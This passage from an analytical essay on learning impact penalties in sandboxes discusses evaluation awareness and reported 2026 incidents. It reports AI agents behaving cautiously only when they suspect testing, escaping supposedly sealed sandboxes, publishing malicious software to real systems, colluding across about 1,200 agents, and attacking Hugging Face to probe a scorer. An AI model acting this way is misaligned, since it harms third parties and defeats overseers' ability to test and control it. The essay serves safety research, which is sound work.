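Suppose vases in the simulator reappear after they break, so the agent learns only a small penalty for breaking them. In the agent's model of the world, broken vases stay broken, but cushions that fall on the floor are usually back on the sofa by evening. If the agent matches simulated features to real ones by appearance, it applies the same penalty to breaking real vases, which is far too small. If it matches them by how they change, it applies the penalty to knocking down cushions instead, and it can tell that its training contained nothing like a real vase.

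So the proposal could correct a kind of error that more training in the same sandbox can't. But the result depends on what "closest" means, which Armstrong did not define. The agent also needs a model of the world that it didn't learn in the simulator. A language model can learn from text that broken vases stay broken, but the agents in the early AUP experiments could learn only from their grid worlds. Schimpf and Fluri list as future work the question of what an agent could learn if it knew, like a pilot in a simulator, that it was in training.

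The comparison with pilots also assumes good motives. A pilot wants to land the real aircraft safely, so their behavior in the simulator is a reasonable guide to their behavior in the air. An agent without that motive may behave carefully when it knows it is in a simulator and differently once deployed.

### Telling tests from real use

Language models can often tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which frontier models reached an AUC of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. AUC here is the chance of telling a random test from a random piece of real use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes, however, that in earlier work the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

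Models rarely mention this awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a judge scored 3,000 samples from each of six models for explicit mentions of being tested, and more than 93.9% received the lowest score. Yet simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real conversations using the internal activity of every model in the study. Test prompts and real conversations also differ in style, which may account for some of the separation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, reports that the internal signals persisted when researchers rewrote the prompts, so style is probably not the whole explanation.

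Developers therefore learn little when a model doesn't mention being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentioned being tested during safety evaluations with how often it did so in ordinary use. The rates were similar except on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. This suggests that most of the evaluations did not look contrived to the model, but the report cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

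A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily change its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they thought they were observed. It also cites work in which explicit mentions of being tested had little effect on behavior. By contrast, *Xeno-Interpretability* cites tests for scheming in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being evaluated, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. The evidence so far suggests that recognizing a test has a small effect on most models but can be important in tests of deliberate deception.

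Even a small effect matters if a policy learns to be cautious only in tests. Suppose a harmful shortcut gains an agent 0.4, and the agent has learned in training to expect a penalty of 1 for taking it in tests and no penalty elsewhere. If the agent assigns a probability $q$ to being in a test, the expected penalty is $q$, so it takes the shortcut whenever $q$ is below 0.4. If $q$ is 0.9 in the sandbox and 0.1 after deployment, designers would see no damage in testing and a great deal afterwards.

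An agent that calculates AUP's penalty before every action is less exposed, because the formula applies whether or not the agent thinks it is in a test. But its Q-functions can still be wrong if the sandbox looks like the world but has different dynamics.

Some awareness of being tested may be impossible to remove. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates awareness that comes from the test environment from awareness that comes from the task. The UK's AI Security Institute distinguished the two using records of its own staff's work with a coding agent. Its researchers could make an environment more realistic, but many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test. The same difficulty applies to any penalty meant for rare and serious harms.

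One proposal is to make the agent suspect that deployment is also a test. Developers would release it into a series of ever larger simulations, so that it could never be sure it had reached the real world. In the example above, this would work if it kept $q$ above 0.4. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that the plan is unlikely to help, because an AI has many ways to discover that it is not in a simulation and current models can already recognize many tests.

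### Realism against containment

Designers face the warm-up dilemma when they decide whether to connect a sandbox to the world. Connecting it would remove many of the differences between the sandbox and deployment, but the agent's mistakes would then have real consequences. Suppose an office agent is learning a penalty for sending harmful emails. In a sealed sandbox, nobody receives them. An email that would lose a customer has no effect on anything the agent can measure, so the agent learns no penalty for it. If the designers connect the sandbox to real inboxes, the agent can learn what its emails do, but it has to send them first.

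Compromises reduce the problem without removing it. Designers can write programs that act as the recipients, but the agent will learn only the reactions that the designers foresaw. They can use records of real correspondence, but these do not show how people would have answered the agent's emails. They can also let the agent write to real people once a supervisor has approved each message. This is much safer than unsupervised contact, but the agent gets no experience of sending the harmful emails that the supervisor rejects.

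The compromises work best when the designers already understand the effects they want the agent to avoid. For example, programmers know what deleting a file does, so they can simulate deletion accurately in a sealed sandbox. But a general impact penalty is meant to cover effects that nobody has listed, and a sealed sandbox is most likely to leave those out.

The same conflict arises in safety testing. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test that deliberately gave it internet access. After incidents in its own tests, Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds against its risks.

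### Test agents that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes models that gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems from sandboxes that were supposed to be sealed. The models' exercises were to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's network. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

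The models reached different conclusions about their surroundings. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, concluded that it was in a simulation, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model treated real computers as simulated for most of its run, then realized that its target was real and stopped.

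Anthropic found these incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from those runs would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. The review included runs in which a model could have obtained internet access but did not, so the one-in-23,500 rate does not estimate how often a model misbehaves when it has an open connection.

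Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, reasoning that the models had believed their targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in a later, longer assessment, which added a fourth incident, and wrote that it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they said they believed. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly acted as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the run's history were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system.

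These results count against the plan to restrain an agent by making it suspect it is in a simulation. The plan assumes that an unsure agent will be careful in case someone is watching, but Mythos 5 used the possibility of a simulation as a reason to continue.

Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated copy of a misconfigured exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In a replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this result implies for the real world. A simulation can't easily show whether a model would stop if it discovered that its environment was real.

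A much larger incident occurred at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis, so the details are less certain than the overall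 scale.

These agents correctly believed they were in a scored test, and unlike Mythos 5, they did not need to decide whether the internet was real. Many of them had tasks that were accidentally impossible. The agents also assumed, wrongly as far as METR could tell, that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. Agents joined it even though they recognized it was outside the scope of their tasks.

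CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behavior emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several early warning signs or failed to act on them. The sandbox had produced useful evidence about the agents, but OpenAI did not use it in time.

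Both companies changed their sandboxes and their training. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists plans for tighter network controls, regular security testing, monitoring of the models' reasoning, further alignment work and a centralized process for handling incidents. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training environments. It now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that each task can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen.

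Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim turns out to be false, the model has to work out what else might be false, whereas the instruction still applies even if the model has access. This supports Armstrong's preference for being open with an agent about its training, although Anthropic's false claim was accidental.

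None of these incidents involved an impact penalty, so they don't show that one would have failed. The models' task was to break into computers, so a penalty strong enough to prevent every intrusion would also have prevented the exercises. A penalty might have discouraged the intrusions on real systems, but only if it counted changes to those systems as impact. A penalty that relied on the model's own account of its surroundings would have treated the 15 real systems as part of the simulation.

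The incidents bear on where an agent can safely learn its penalty. AUP's warm-up begins with random actions, on the assumption that the sandbox will contain their effects, which is reasonable for an agent in a grid world. If an agent can find and exploit software weaknesses, designers would have to secure and monitor the sandbox as carefully as any system connected to the world. They would also have to allow for agents acting together. METR found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, and a penalty that one agent learned by itself in a sandbox would not have included the effects of cooperation.
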